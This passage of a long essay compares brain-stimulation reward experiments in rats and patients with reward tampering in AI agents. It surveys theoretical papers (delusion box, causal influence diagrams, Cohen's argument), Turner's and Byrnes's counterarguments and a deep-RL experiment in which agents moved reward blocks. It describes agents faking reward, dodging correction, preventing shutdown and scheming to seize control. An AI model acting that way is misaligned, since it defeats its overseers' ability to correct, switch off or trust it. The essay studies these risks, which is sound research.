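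In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used this measure on rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus. Stimulating this area often makes rats eat, and one explanation was that it made food taste better. During stimulation, the rats ate at least four times as much as normal, but they did not lick their lips more when they tasted sugar. If anything, they gaped and shook their heads as if it were bitter.

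Experiments on dopamine also suggest that it affects wanting more than pleasure. Rats left with about 1% of their normal dopamine still reacted normally to sweetness. People with Parkinson's disease, who also lose much of their dopamine, give sweet tastes normal ratings. Raising dopamine in the nucleus accumbens made rats work harder for sugar but didn't increase their liking reactions.

The current itself could still be pleasant. A rat might find sugar no sweeter during stimulation and still enjoy the stimulation, as Berridge and Kringelbach acknowledge.

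Researchers have also found small areas of the brain that seem to amplify pleasure, which an electrode could easily miss. In a spot of about one cubic millimetre in the rat's nucleus accumbens, opioid drugs at least doubled the liking reactions to sugar. The same drugs halved those reactions when applied further back in the accumbens. Dopamine stimulation in the sensitive spot increased appetite but didn't change the liking reactions. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes the circuit for liking as small and fragile compared with the large dopamine system for wanting. If that is right, a current that spreads through the medial forebrain bundle is more likely to produce wanting than liking, because there is more of the wanting system for it to reach.

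### Rereading B-19's record

Berridge and Kringelbach looked to human patients, above all B-19, to find out whether the stimulation itself is pleasant. They point out that the pleasure in B-19's record is Heath's description, and that Heath never quotes him as saying the stimulation felt good or describes any exclamation or other outward sign of enjoyment. The stimulation made B-19 want to press the button, and it also made him want sex more rather than replacing it.

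BBC's *The science of addiction* goes further and says that B-19 didn't seem to enjoy the experience at all. That claim is too strong, because Heath listed pleasure among the effects. Heath mostly wrote about his patients in the third person, so the lack of a quotation from B-19 expressing pleasure is weak evidence by itself. But Heath expected and needed stimulation to produce pleasure, so he had every reason to print a delighted remark if B-19 had made one. The record is good evidence that B-19 wanted the stimulation, but we can't reliably judge from it how much he enjoyed it.

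The wanting explanation fits some later patients better. Berridge and Kringelbach describe people who had electrodes implanted in the nucleus accumbens to treat depression and usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. When doctors switched it on for one man in Cologne, he noticed no change but remarked that he had never seen the city's cathedral and planned to go. He went the day after his operation. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again, which she had last enjoyed 12 years earlier. The doctors reported no feelings of pleasure in either patient.

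The Tübingen man also had an electrode in his nucleus accumbens, and he rated his happiness at 10 out of 10. So an electrode in this region can apparently produce desire without noticeable pleasure in one patient and near ecstasy in another. Berridge and Kringelbach accept that some electrodes relieve pain or anxiety and that others may cause real pleasure, but they claim that most of the famous "pleasure electrodes" probably did not.

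They also suggest that people can mistake strong wanting for pleasure, even in themselves, because eager anticipation feels positive. This might explain why some patients called the stimulation pleasant, but it makes the theory harder to test. If any report of pleasure could be a mistake, researchers can't test the theory by asking patients and need an independent measure, such as the facial reactions they use in rats.

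### Wanting something that hurts

One animal experiment provides striking evidence for wanting without liking. According to the BBC, Berridge fitted a cage with a small metal stick that gave rats a mild electric shock when they touched it. An ordinary rat touched it once or twice and then kept away. When Berridge activated a rat's dopamine system, the rat became engrossed in the stick, sniffing and nuzzling it and returning to it repeatedly for five or ten minutes despite the shocks. The stick had no obvious appeal, but the experiment doesn't rule out that the activation itself felt good while the rat was near it.

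If stimulation directly increases wanting, it should affect behaviour immediately, before the animal learns anything new. Free bursts of stimulation had this effect on Ilango and colleagues' mice, which started pressing again after a pause. The mice hadn't pressed for those bursts, so the bursts could not have taught them that pressing worked. More likely, the bursts made the mice readier to use what they already knew.

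Wanting also differs from blindly repeating a movement. In *Optogenetic self-stimulation in the nucleus accumbens* (Cole, Robinson and Berridge, 2018), mice could touch a metal spout to get one second of light to neurons in the accumbens, and the experimenters moved the spout twice over nine days. Mice whose light-sensitive neurons carried the D1 dopamine receptor averaged more than 500 touches per half-hour session. If they had learned only a fixed movement, they would have kept reaching for the spout's old position.

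Mice with a different type of light-sensitive neuron, which carries the D2 receptor, also worked for light at the spout, but less. But when they could get the same light just by going to one corner of a box, they showed no preference for that corner, and a few gradually avoided it. The same stimulation can therefore seem rewarding in one task and neutral or even unpleasant in another, which is a good reason to distrust any single measure of reward.

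### How temporal-difference learning works

The learning explanation borrows from computer science. In temporal-difference learning, a learner updates its predictions of reward from one moment to the next, without waiting to see how everything turns out. Suppose that a light comes on, then a tone sounds, and then a monkey gets juice worth 1. The learner stores one value for the light and another for the tone, both of which start at 0. At each step, it calculates the prediction error and adds a fraction of it, called the learning rate, to V, the value of the situation it has just left. With r for the reward and V_next for the value of the situation it is now in, and leaving out the discount for later rewards, this gives

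error = r + V_next − V

new V = V + (learning rate × error).

The learning rate in this example is 0.1. On the first trial, nothing changes when the tone follows the light, because both have a value of 0. When the juice arrives, the error is 1, so the tone's value rises to 0.1. On the second trial, the tone already has a value of 0.1, so its arrival produces an error of 0.1 and the light's value rises to 0.01. The juice is now slightly less surprising, so its error is 0.9 and the tone's value rises to 0.19.

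After many trials, the light and the tone both have a value of about 1, and neither the tone nor the juice produces an error. The light still produces one because it comes on without warning, so the error has moved from the reward to the earliest sign of it.

Dopamine neurons behave much the same way. They fire a burst when a reward is unexpected. After training, they fire at the cue and respond little to the reward. If the expected reward doesn't come, their firing drops below its usual rate, which matches a negative error. *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction* (Keiflin and Janak, 2015) summarises these recordings, which Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues first made in monkeys. In 1996 Read Montague and colleagues proposed that the dopamine burst is the brain's version of the prediction error.

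A reward prediction error is different from pleasure. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) gives the example of a soda machine. If it drops two sodas for the price of one, you get a positive error and are more willing to use it next time. If it drops one, as you expected, there is no error and nothing to learn, but you still enjoy the drink.

### A dopamine surge that prediction can't cancel

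An ordinary reward stops teaching once the learner expects it. A. David Redish, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, asked what would happen if a drug kept producing the error signal anyway. In 2004 Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, changed the formula to

error = max(r + V_next − V + D, D),

where D is the dopamine surge that the drug causes and "max" means the larger of the two quantities.

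The first quantity is the ordinary error with D added. By itself, it would make the drug act like any other reward, and V would rise until it cancelled D and learning stopped. The second quantity prevents this by keeping the error from falling below D, however much reward the animal expects.

A numerical example with a learning rate of 0.1 shows the difference. It compares a natural reward of 1 with a surge of 1 that comes without a reward. Nothing of value follows in either case, so V_next is 0.

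| Trials | Value after a natural reward (r = 1, D = 0) | Value after a surge (r = 0, D = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 5.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

Each natural reward closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the value and 1, while each surge adds 0.1 however high the value already is.

Redish gave his simulated drug a reward of 1 and a surge of only 0.025. With the learning rate used here, its value would reach 1 after about 36 doses, much like that of any other reward. It would then rise by 0.0025 a dose and take about 400 more doses to reach 2. Redish uses this slow rise to explain a gradual transition from casual use to compulsion. In his simulations, rising costs reduced drug use only about half as steeply as they reduced the pursuit of natural rewards. A simulated user with more experience was more likely to choose the drug, but could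 still choose a large enough alternative instead.

Redish's model was about drugs, but it should apply at least as well to stimulating dopamine neurons with light. Keiflin and Janak note that injected cocaine raises dopamine after a delay and out of sync with the animal's behavior, whereas a laser can fire the moment the animal presses the lever.

He thought it "highly unlikely" that a drug's value really grows forever, because the brain compensates for repeated use. He tried a version in which each dose weakened dopamine's effect by 1%, and the values stayed finite. In the example with a surge of 1, the value would then level off at about 10, still ten times the value of the natural reward.

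The mice in Rossi and colleagues' experiment fit the model less well. In the model, the value of the press is 5 after 50 surges. If the light then stops working, each press produces a negative error that lowers the value by a tenth. It takes 16 presses for the value to fall below 1, the starting point for a well-learned food reward. Animals should therefore keep pressing longer for missing light than for missing food, but these mice quit faster. Redish concedes that temporal-difference learning describes extinction poorly even for natural rewards, so the quick quitting may be a problem for all temporal-difference models, not only his.

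### Testing the model on blocked learning

Redish's model makes a prediction about an effect called blocking. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone predicts sugar. If an experimenter then presents a light with the tone, followed by the same sugar, the rat learns little about the light because the tone already predicts the sugar, so there is no prediction error to learn from.

According to *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, the evidence that dopamine neurons supply the prediction error was almost entirely correlational until researchers could control these neurons with light. Keiflin and Janak describe a direct test that Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues published in 2013. Steinberg's team trained rats to expect sugar after a sound and then added a visual cue. They stimulated dopamine neurons in one group while the rats consumed the expected sugar, and gave a control group the same stimulation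 between trials.

When the visual cue later appeared alone, the control rats largely ignored it, as blocking predicts. The rats that had received stimulation with the sugar went to where the sugar used to arrive. In another experiment, stimulating dopamine neurons when expected sugar failed to come made the rats slower to stop seeking it.

This is strong evidence that a brief burst of dopamine can cause learning where there would normally be none, but weaker evidence that the burst is a pure error signal. The stimulation might instead have worked as an extra reward, with the brain calculating the error as usual, since a second helping of sugar would also have been better than expected.

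Cocaine raises dopamine too, so under Redish's model, animals trained with cocaine should never show blocking. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*. Redish reports that their animals did show blocking, contrary to his model.

Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) found a second problem with Redish's model in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*. They trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. In the model, even a small dose adds value, so the remaining lever should have become more attractive, but the rats' behaviour did not fit this prediction.

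A later experiment did partly support the model. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, tested rats with both food and nicotine. All the rats showed normal blocking with food, and most showed it with nicotine, but those that responded most strongly to nicotine learned about the added cue as if the drug were still unexpected.

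Redish takes this to mean that his model may describe the minority of animals that become addicted, while most animals regulate their intake. He arrived at this interpretation after the earlier tests had failed, so it needs new tests. The proposed division resembles the one between perseverers and renouncers in the shock experiments, but nobody has shown that the same animals would be vulnerable on every test.

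The negative results with cocaine are compatible with Steinberg's experiment, because her team triggered a dopamine burst precisely timed to the sugar, while cocaine produces many bursts spread over minutes. But the cocaine results do suggest that a dopamine increase alone is not enough to cause runaway prediction errors. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (2025) raises the broader doubt that models treating addiction as a compulsion caused by dopamine errors may miss much of what people with addictions experience.

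### Do electrodes work through dopamine at all?

Redish's model could be correct about dopamine and still fail to explain the behaviour of Olds's rats. On the traditional account, current in the medial forebrain bundle excites fibres that excite dopamine neurons, and the rat works for the resulting dopamine. Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues argue against this account in their 2020 study, based on the effects of a drug that blocks the removal of dopamine.

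The drug increased how much work the rats would do for light delivered to their dopamine neurons, and it reduced the amount of stimulation they needed to reach a given level of reward. In an earlier study from the same laboratory, rats worked for electrical stimulation of the bundle, and the drug changed only how much work they would do. If the reward signal from the electrode had to pass through the dopamine neurons, boosting dopamine should also have let those rats reach the same level of reward with a weaker current.

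Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues propose instead that the bundle contains a separate route to reward, which doesn't depend on dopamine neurons and joins the dopamine neurons' route further on. Electrodes in the bundle do cause dopamine release, so dopamine may still affect how hard a rat works. But given the result, we can't assume that an electrode overwrites a dopamine prediction error. Experiments with light test that idea much better than the classic experiments with current.

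### What animals learn from dopamine stimulation

Stimulating dopamine neurons can change what animals choose. In *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques*, Stauffer, Lak and colleagues (2016) showed two monkeys pairs of unfamiliar images. Choosing either image earned the same amount of juice, but choosing one of them also delivered light to the monkey's dopamine neurons. The monkeys chose at random at first and came to prefer the image paired with stimulation after about ten trials. Light on the other side of the brain, where the neurons weren't sensitive to it, had no effect.

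In one monkey, dopamine neurons also began to respond more strongly to images that predicted stimulation, as they do to images that predict a larger reward. Another monkey preferred such images even when no juice came with them. The monkeys made each choice before the light came on, so their choices must have reflected learning rather than an immediate boost to wanting.

*Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* lists similar results from other tasks and reports that, conversely, animals avoid places where experimenters have inhibited their dopamine neurons. We would expect both results if stimulation imitates a positive prediction error and inhibition imitates a negative one.

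Berridge and Kringelbach aren't convinced that learning is dopamine's main function. In most of these experiments, the animal's hunger or thirst stays about the same, so only learning can change how attractive a cue is. When hunger varies, a cue can become more or less attractive without any new learning, and dopamine activity changes accordingly. According to the notes to a Hear This Idea podcast (2020), Berridge accepts that dopamine neurons follow the temporal-difference model very well when new learning alone determines a reward's value.

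The wanting and learning explanations partly overlap. Redish argues that value in his model resembles wanting more than liking, because it guides what the agent pursues. In his account, the brain needs dopamine to learn what to want, but dopamine isn't wanting itself.

A more serious challenge comes from *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), which describes three experiments in which researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats were learning which events followed which. If the stimulation had acted like the error in the formula, it should have added value to the cues that came before it, but the cues gained no value. Instead, the rats learned to associate the cues with the events that came next, whether those were rewards or other neutral cues.

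Animals will nonetheless work for dopamine stimulation. In 2024, Samuel Millard, Melissa Sharpe and colleagues published evidence in *Nature Neuroscience* that its value as a reward depends on how fast the neurons fire. At 20 pulses a second, which is close to a natural prediction error, cues paired with stimulation gained no value. Rats would work for the stimulation when every press delivered it, but not when it took more than one press. At 50 pulses a second, rats worked hard for it and treated it as a specific reward, much like a particular food.

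Rossi and colleagues stimulated their mice with 50 laser pulses a second. If Millard and colleagues are right, this probably gave the mice something more like an artificial reward than an exaggerated version of the brain's normal teaching signal. The mice would have been able to expect that reward, seek it and stop seeking it once it was gone, which would explain why they quit so quickly when the laser stopped working. Redish's model predicts this result incorrectly.

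### The corresponding parts of an artificial agent

Stimulation might overwrite the animal's training signal, its desire or its evaluation of the outcome. Each has a rough counterpart in a learning agent, and interfering with each one has a different effect.

The training signal corresponds to the prediction error, and the evaluation corresponds to the reward, r. The reward is the closest thing to pleasure in such an agent, although nothing in the mathematics implies that the agent feels any. Desire corresponds to the score the agent gives an action when choosing. In simple agents this score is just the learned value, but a designer or an intruder could add to the score without changing the learned value.

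Suppose an agent with the same learning rate of 0.1 presses a lever that normally earns a reward of 1. Something interferes with one of these three quantities for the first 50 presses, then stops.

| Interference | Learned value after 50 presses | After ten more, without interference |
|---|---|---|
| Reward raised from 1 to 2 | 1.99, levelling off at 2 | 1.35 |
| Error held at 1 | 5.00, still rising | 2.39 |
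| Choice score raised | 0.99, as normal | 1.00 |

Raising the reward increases the value the agent assigns to the lever, but only up to a limit, because the agent comes to expect the larger reward. Holding the prediction error at 1 removes that limit. Raising the choice score makes the agent press more often while the interference lasts, but the agent learns nothing false about the lever.

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that changes its reward by filling its camera view with fake diamonds. It still calculates its prediction errors correctly, but from a false reward. In Redish's drug user, the prediction error itself is faulty, while the change in Berridge's rat at the electrified stick was probably closer to a raised choice score. All three changes might produce a high rate of pressing.

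Whether stimulation changes the evaluation of an outcome or the prediction error matters more if the agent plans. Redish describes experiments in which animals learned to press a lever for food, and researchers then made the food unappealing by pairing it with nausea. Animals with little training stopped pressing because they took the outcome into account, while those with long training kept pressing out of habit. An agent that plans can likewise change its behaviour as soon as its evaluation of an outcome changes, whereas a false prediction error affects it only through its stored values.

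People who cite the rats as an example of reward tampering in AI usually assume that the electrode replaced the reward. The fast stimulation in Millard and colleagues' experiment fits that assumption fairly well. But increased wanting explains the famous experiments with hypothalamic electrodes at least as well as a replaced reward does. If the electrode increased the rat's wanting, the rat is not an example of an agent that has worked out how to get more reward.

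## Does theory predict that a learning agent will tamper?

Most theoretical work on reward tampering assumes an agent that works out how to get more reward. It is fairly easy to show that such an agent will tamper with its reward if it has a way to. Researchers disagree about the harder question of whether training produces such agents.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined the "delusion box" that Hibbard compared to the rat's lever. The box sits between an agent and the rest of its world, and everything the agent observes passes through it. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also programs the box to either pass on the next observation unchanged or replace it with anything the agent chooses.

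The agent follows the design of AIXI, a theoretical learner that considers every environment a computer program could produce, weighs each by its plausibility, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power. But it never fails through bad reasoning, so if it uses the box, the cause must be the utility it maximises. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has explored enough to suspect that the box exists.

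They first consider a reinforcement learner, whose utility is its reward, a number between 0 and 1 that arrives with each observation. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability the agent gives to having a box, and r the average reward it would earn without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), since in a world without a box the agent could at best earn 1 by honest work. The agent will therefore use the box once

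P > 1 / (2 − r).

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent needs to be two-thirds sure that it has a box. If honest work earns 0.9, it needs to be about 91% sure. The more honest work earns, the surer the agent needs to be, but some level of confidence is enough as long as honest work earns less than 1.

Agents without a reward signal can have the same problem. One of Ring and Orseau's agents gets utility once, when its observations match a goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. Suppose it could use the box to fake the right observations in two steps, or achieve the goal in five. It would choose the box if it thought the chance of having one was greater than one in eight. Another agent gets utility by predicting its observations correctly, so it programs the box to show something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to leave the box alone, because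 it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself.

The goal-seeker and the predictor blind themselves by using the box, but the reinforcement learner replaces only its reward and can still see everything else. A rat with an electrode is similar to the reinforcement learner, since the current leaves its eyes and ears working.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. In a simple case, the code either stays intact or becomes a program that does nothing useful. The best reinforcement learner then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it already gets the maximum reward from the box and can lose only the ability to keep using it.

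### Following the arrows from action to reward

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to look for reasons an agent might have to tamper in a particular set-up. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show what can affect what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can do so and the event would raise its observed reward. Changing something can therefore be an instrumental goal only if a path of arrows leads from a decision, through that thing, to a reward.

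In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the designer wants the agent to earn reward along the path

action → position of the stones → reward.

But the weights on rocks and diamonds are also squares on the grid, which creates a second path:

action → weights → reward.

With one diamond and two rocks on the grid and weights that start out wrong, the agent's best possible reward depends on what it does about the weights:

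| What the agent does | Weight on diamonds | Weight on rocks | Best reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| Walks around the user | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| Walks around the user and flips the diamond weight | +1 | +1 | 3 |

The agent that does what the designer intended receives the least reward. An agent that maximises observed reward will choose the bottom row, provided it has enough time left to benefit.

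Everitt and colleagues point out that a diagram can show that an agent has no reason to tamper, but not that it has one, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. For example, if the reward function already gave the maximum reward everywhere, the agent would gain nothing by changing it. Showing that an agent has a reason to tamper therefore requires the table as well as the path.

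Input tampering can also disadvantage the agent. In the version of the grid with fake diamonds, the agent and the reward function share a camera, so the fakes block the agent's view. If the reward function had a separate camera, the agent could place fakes in front of that camera and still see where it was going, which would make tampering more attractive.

An agent may not find a way to get more reward even when one exists. Everitt and colleagues say that incentives to tamper matter mainly for systems capable enough to exploit them. They leave open whether exploiting them requires advanced reasoning about cause and effect.

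### Why an agent might experiment on its reward

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) try to explain how an agent would come to see its reward as something it could control. They argue that a sufficiently advanced agent will be unsure what its reward refers to and will try to find out.

In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment. Suppose a magic box has a screen that shows how good the world is on a scale from 0 to 1. A camera reads the screen and sends the number to the agent as its reward. Two explanations then fit everything the agent has experienced. Its reward might be the number on the screen, which Cohen calls the *distal* model, or the number the camera sees, which he calls the *proximal* model.

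The agent could test the distal model by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper, which would refute the distal model. No test could refute the alternative model, in which the reward depends on what reaches the camera, because the reward always does depend on that.

Cohen sets out six assumptions behind the conclusion that the agent will intervene:

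1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will pay for information that is worth the price.
3. It doesn't start out with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

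Whether a test is worthwhile depends on the probability the agent assigns to the proximal model. Suppose that probability is 1%, testing loses the agent 1 unit of reward, and controlling the camera would raise its reward from 0.5 to 1 per step for 1,000 steps. The expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5 units, so the agent should run the test. If the probability were one in a billion, the expected benefit would be only 0.0000005 units, and the agent shouldn't run it.

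Cohen thinks a chess program is in the second situation, because "I get reward for winning at chess" is a much simpler idea than "I am on Earth, and a computer here rewards me when it registers a win". But an agent that does useful work in the real world already has to understand cameras and computers, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

One of the podcast's hosts suggested showing the agent some tampered rewards in training and telling it that they don't count. Cohen replied that this would require some signal, such as a button. The proximal model would then become "the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which is a little more complicated but still fits the evidence. He thought that enough such complications might lead the agent to ignore the proximal model, and said he would like someone to investigate this.

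If the agent covered the camera, people would switch it off. An agent that plans far ahead would try to prevent such interference, and it would always have a reason to make its reward more secure. Cohen gives the example of an agent that could raise its chance of keeping maximum reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999% by building a defence against comets. It would build the defence, using energy that people need to grow food. He doesn't expect other advanced AI systems to protect us, because they would also try to control their own rewards, and the first agent could offer them that control.

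These arguments all depend on the first assumption. Cohen and colleagues assume an agent that forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from and chooses its actions accordingly. Ring and Orseau define their reinforcement learner as maximising reward, and Everitt and colleagues define their standard agent the same way. None of these papers shows that training would produce the agent it describes.

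### An agent that never presses the button

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that training usually wouldn't lead an agent to tamper with its reward. His argument mainly concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent so that the actions it took before a reward become more likely. He imagines a person training a robot to put away rubbish by pressing a reward button whenever it succeeds. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, which presumably had to do with rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn what the button does, but no reward has ever strengthened a tendency to press it, so Turner sees no reason why the robot would try to.

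Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms eventually find the behaviour with the highest reward, but the proofs hold only if the agent keeps trying everything. Turner points out that a real agent can't do this, because it would soon try something that destroyed it.

This gives less protection the longer the robot trains. Suppose the robot has a one in a million chance of pressing the button on each attempt at its task. Over 100,000 attempts, it has about a 90% chance of never pressing the button. Over ten million attempts, that chance falls to about one in 22,000. The real odds would change as the robot learned, but for an agent that learns only by trial and error, a rare accident becomes likely with enough training. Turner accepts that an early accidental press would make further presses more likely. He advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can predict what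 pressing it would do.

He also rejects the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for high reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a red object, training selects for robots that seek red objects just as strongly as for robots that seek reward. Evolution selected our ancestors for having many surviving descendants, yet few people make that their main aim.

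In his other main argument, a robot that cares about putting away rubbish could foresee that pressing the button would make it care about pressing buttons instead. The rubbish would then stay where it was, so the robot would leave the button alone.

This is plausible, but an agent that protects its goals in this way may cause a different problem. Turner's colleague Quintin Pope remarked that such an AI might seize the button to stop anyone from changing its values. In the grid, an agent that judged every outcome by its current weights would have no reason to flip them, but it would walk around the user to avoid correction and keep collecting rocks. This is feedback tampering, so an agent can interfere with its reward process without caring about reward.

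### Can an agent get high reward without trying to?

On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen answered Turner's argument by imagining an agent that faces one new video game after another. It can't rely on habits from earlier games, so it has to use something it observes, such as the score, to work out what to do. The agent could interfere with whatever observation it uses. Cohen also doubts that an agent could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it.

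He thinks part of the dispute is about words. One person says a chess program wants to win, and another says it believes reward comes from winning, but both expect it to play the same moves. Their predictions would differ only if the program could get the reward without winning.

Cohen replied that evolution is slow and responds only to what actually happens. Sperm banks haven't existed for long enough to shape human behaviour. A learning algorithm with a model of the world can simulate a world with sperm banks and train the agent to do well in it. This seems to me the most serious challenge to Turner's robot example, because an agent trained on simulated situations could learn to press a button it had never touched.

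*Two notions of a goal: target states vs success metrics*, another reply to Turner, argues that training is more like a person's lifetime than like the evolution of the species, because people are born with very few goals and learn most of them from feedback during their lives. It also distinguishes agents that stop learning after training from agents that, like people, never stop. A single press of the button could start a habit in an agent that is still learning, but it does not change what an agent that has stopped learning will do next.

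The training method also doesn't determine what kind of agent it produces. Policy-gradient training only strengthens whatever led to reward, but that may have included planning, and the trained agent may then plan to get reward.

Turner had assumed that an agent would develop other goals before it had any idea of reward, but by 2025 he had changed his mind. A language model has read a great deal about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before its reinforcement learning begins. If it already thinks about getting reward, training could strengthen those thoughts. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce an agent that reliably prefers reward to a finished task when it can have only one of them.

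Developers often try to keep a language model close to its starting point during reinforcement learning, which could limit how far any such change goes. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this restraint becomes unreliable for advanced agents when the starting point is a model that predicts what a trusted person would do. They say that present systems are too weak to show the failure exactly as their theory describes it.

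### When plans come to favour reward

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, reaches a conclusion between Turner's and Cohen's. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he treats human intelligence as the result of reinforcement learning within a lifetime, in a brain that builds a model of the world and plans with it. In *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety*, he traces every human desire, even the desire for justice, directly or indirectly to an innate reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem.

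Reward can teach a person to want things other than reward. In Byrnes's account, the brain credits reward to whatever thought is active when it arrives, so someone who is thinking about cake comes to want cake. To want reward itself, a person needs a concept of it, such as "feeling good", and that concept has to get some of the credit. The brain then judges new plans by these stored associations, even when the person knows that a different plan would bring more reward.

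Byrnes uses himself as an example. He has never taken cocaine, and although he is sure it would give him very intense feelings, imagining it leaves him more or less indifferent. His brain updates its associations strongly after a first-hand experience and hardly at all after he reads a neuroscience paper. According to *AGI and Wireheading*, a forum post about brain-inspired AI, the pull of such a reward is weak before the first experience, and concern for one's family can outweigh it. Afterwards, the brain has a record of an enormous reward and keeps pushing the idea of repeating it.

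Byrnes therefore distinguishes a weak drive to tamper (preferring more reward if nothing else is at stake) from a strong one (wanting more reward no matter what else is lost). He thinks a brain-like AI would probably have the weak drive. It would avoid the strong one as long as something other than reward had also received credit. That condition is easy to meet, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI would choose its other goals over reward when they conflicted.

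This gap between reward and desire is also hard to rely on. Designers use reward to shape what the agent wants, so its desires must follow reward to some extent. But if the agent's estimates came to match reward perfectly, it would judge tampering by the reward it brings and would tamper. Byrnes wants training to stop somewhere between these extremes, but nobody can yet say where.

He also doubts that a tampering AI would sit contentedly, like someone on a drug. Before it started, it could foresee that people would repair it, so it might try to take control first. He agrees with Cohen on this point. In *Self-dialogue: do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs?*, Byrnes argues with himself as an optimist and a pessimist about a brain-like AI whose reward depends on its outward behaviour. The pessimist expects it to scheme, either to get reward directly or to force people to provide it.

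### Do animals have to try it first?

Turner and Byrnes both give experience a large role, and the self-stimulation experiments seem at first to support them. Olds switched on the current for his first rat himself, and his later rats first pressed the lever by accident. Rossi and colleagues' untrained mice had a lever within reach that delivered stimulation on the first press. In each case, the animal pursued the stimulation only after receiving some.

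Nobody could tell a rat what the lever did, so the animals could learn about the stimulation only by feeling it. These experiments therefore never compared animals that had felt the stimulation with animals that only knew about it. They show that experience can be enough to start the behaviour, but they can't show that it is necessary.

The rats that nearly starved are also a poor match for Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner, which protects itself because it can't collect reward after it dies. A rat planning to maximise stimulation over its lifetime would have stopped to eat for the same reason. The starving rats behaved more like learners with a very high stored value for pressing the lever, or a very strong urge to press it, than like planners maximising future reward.

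The woman with the thalamic electrode is a better example of planning. She too had first experienced the stimulation, but she later tampered with the stimulator to get more current than its maximum setting allowed, a level she had presumably never felt. Because she had felt weaker stimulation, she could imagine a stronger version and try to get it.

The woman who begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator showed the same foresight as Turner's robot, but she had already started using it, and she still demanded it back. If foresight protects an agent, it may work much better before the agent first tampers with its reward than afterward.

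Most people who know about brain stimulation don't try to get an electrode implanted. This shows that people can know about a powerful reward without pursuing it, but it is weak evidence that they don't want it. The operation is expensive and risky, few surgeons would perform it on a healthy person, and nobody can promise that it would feel good. Someone who would never consider brain surgery might happily press a button that gave the same stimulation without it.

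Drugs are easier to get, and the evidence from drug use is mixed. Many people who could take cocaine never do, as we would expect from Byrnes's account. But everyone who uses it first took it without having felt its effects. Some were curious or wanted to please their friends, and others had heard that it felt good. Hearing about the effects can therefore be enough to make some people try it, even if the desire for it becomes much stronger after the first dose.

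The animal evidence and Turner's argument both suggest that, for an artificial agent that learns only by trial and error, much depends on how easily it can stumble on tampering and how many attempts it makes. A design that makes tampering easy to find by accident, like a lever that fills half the box, is therefore a bad way to prevent it.

An agent that plans may tamper without first having done so by accident. If it scores each plan by the reward it predicts, it only has to predict correctly that tampering would bring more reward. If it scores plans by associations from its past, as Byrnes thinks people do, it might understand tampering and still have no motivation to do it. Training on imagined outcomes could remove that protection, because the agent's own predictions would then create the association that a person gets from a first dose of a drug.

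## Do artificial agents tamper when they can?

At least one artificial agent has planned to tamper, and done so, without having tried it before. One agent in *AIXIjs*, which plans six steps ahead, began by searching a maze for the square that dispensed reward. Once the square that let it rewrite its sensors came within six steps, it stopped searching and went straight there. Every action then brought the maximum reward, and the agent stopped doing anything useful. It could plan this only because its model of the maze already included what the square did. Most trained agents start without that knowledge and have to find out what tampering does.

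### Learning to move the blocks

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested whether agents would learn to tamper by trial and error. The agents moved around a simulated three-dimensional room and collected apples. Small apples were worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10. Most of the agents read these rewards from the distance between two blocks in the room instead of receiving them directly. Agents could push or carry the blocks like any other object.

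| How the agent received its reward | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| From the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| From the blocks, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Directly | 6% | 14.8 |

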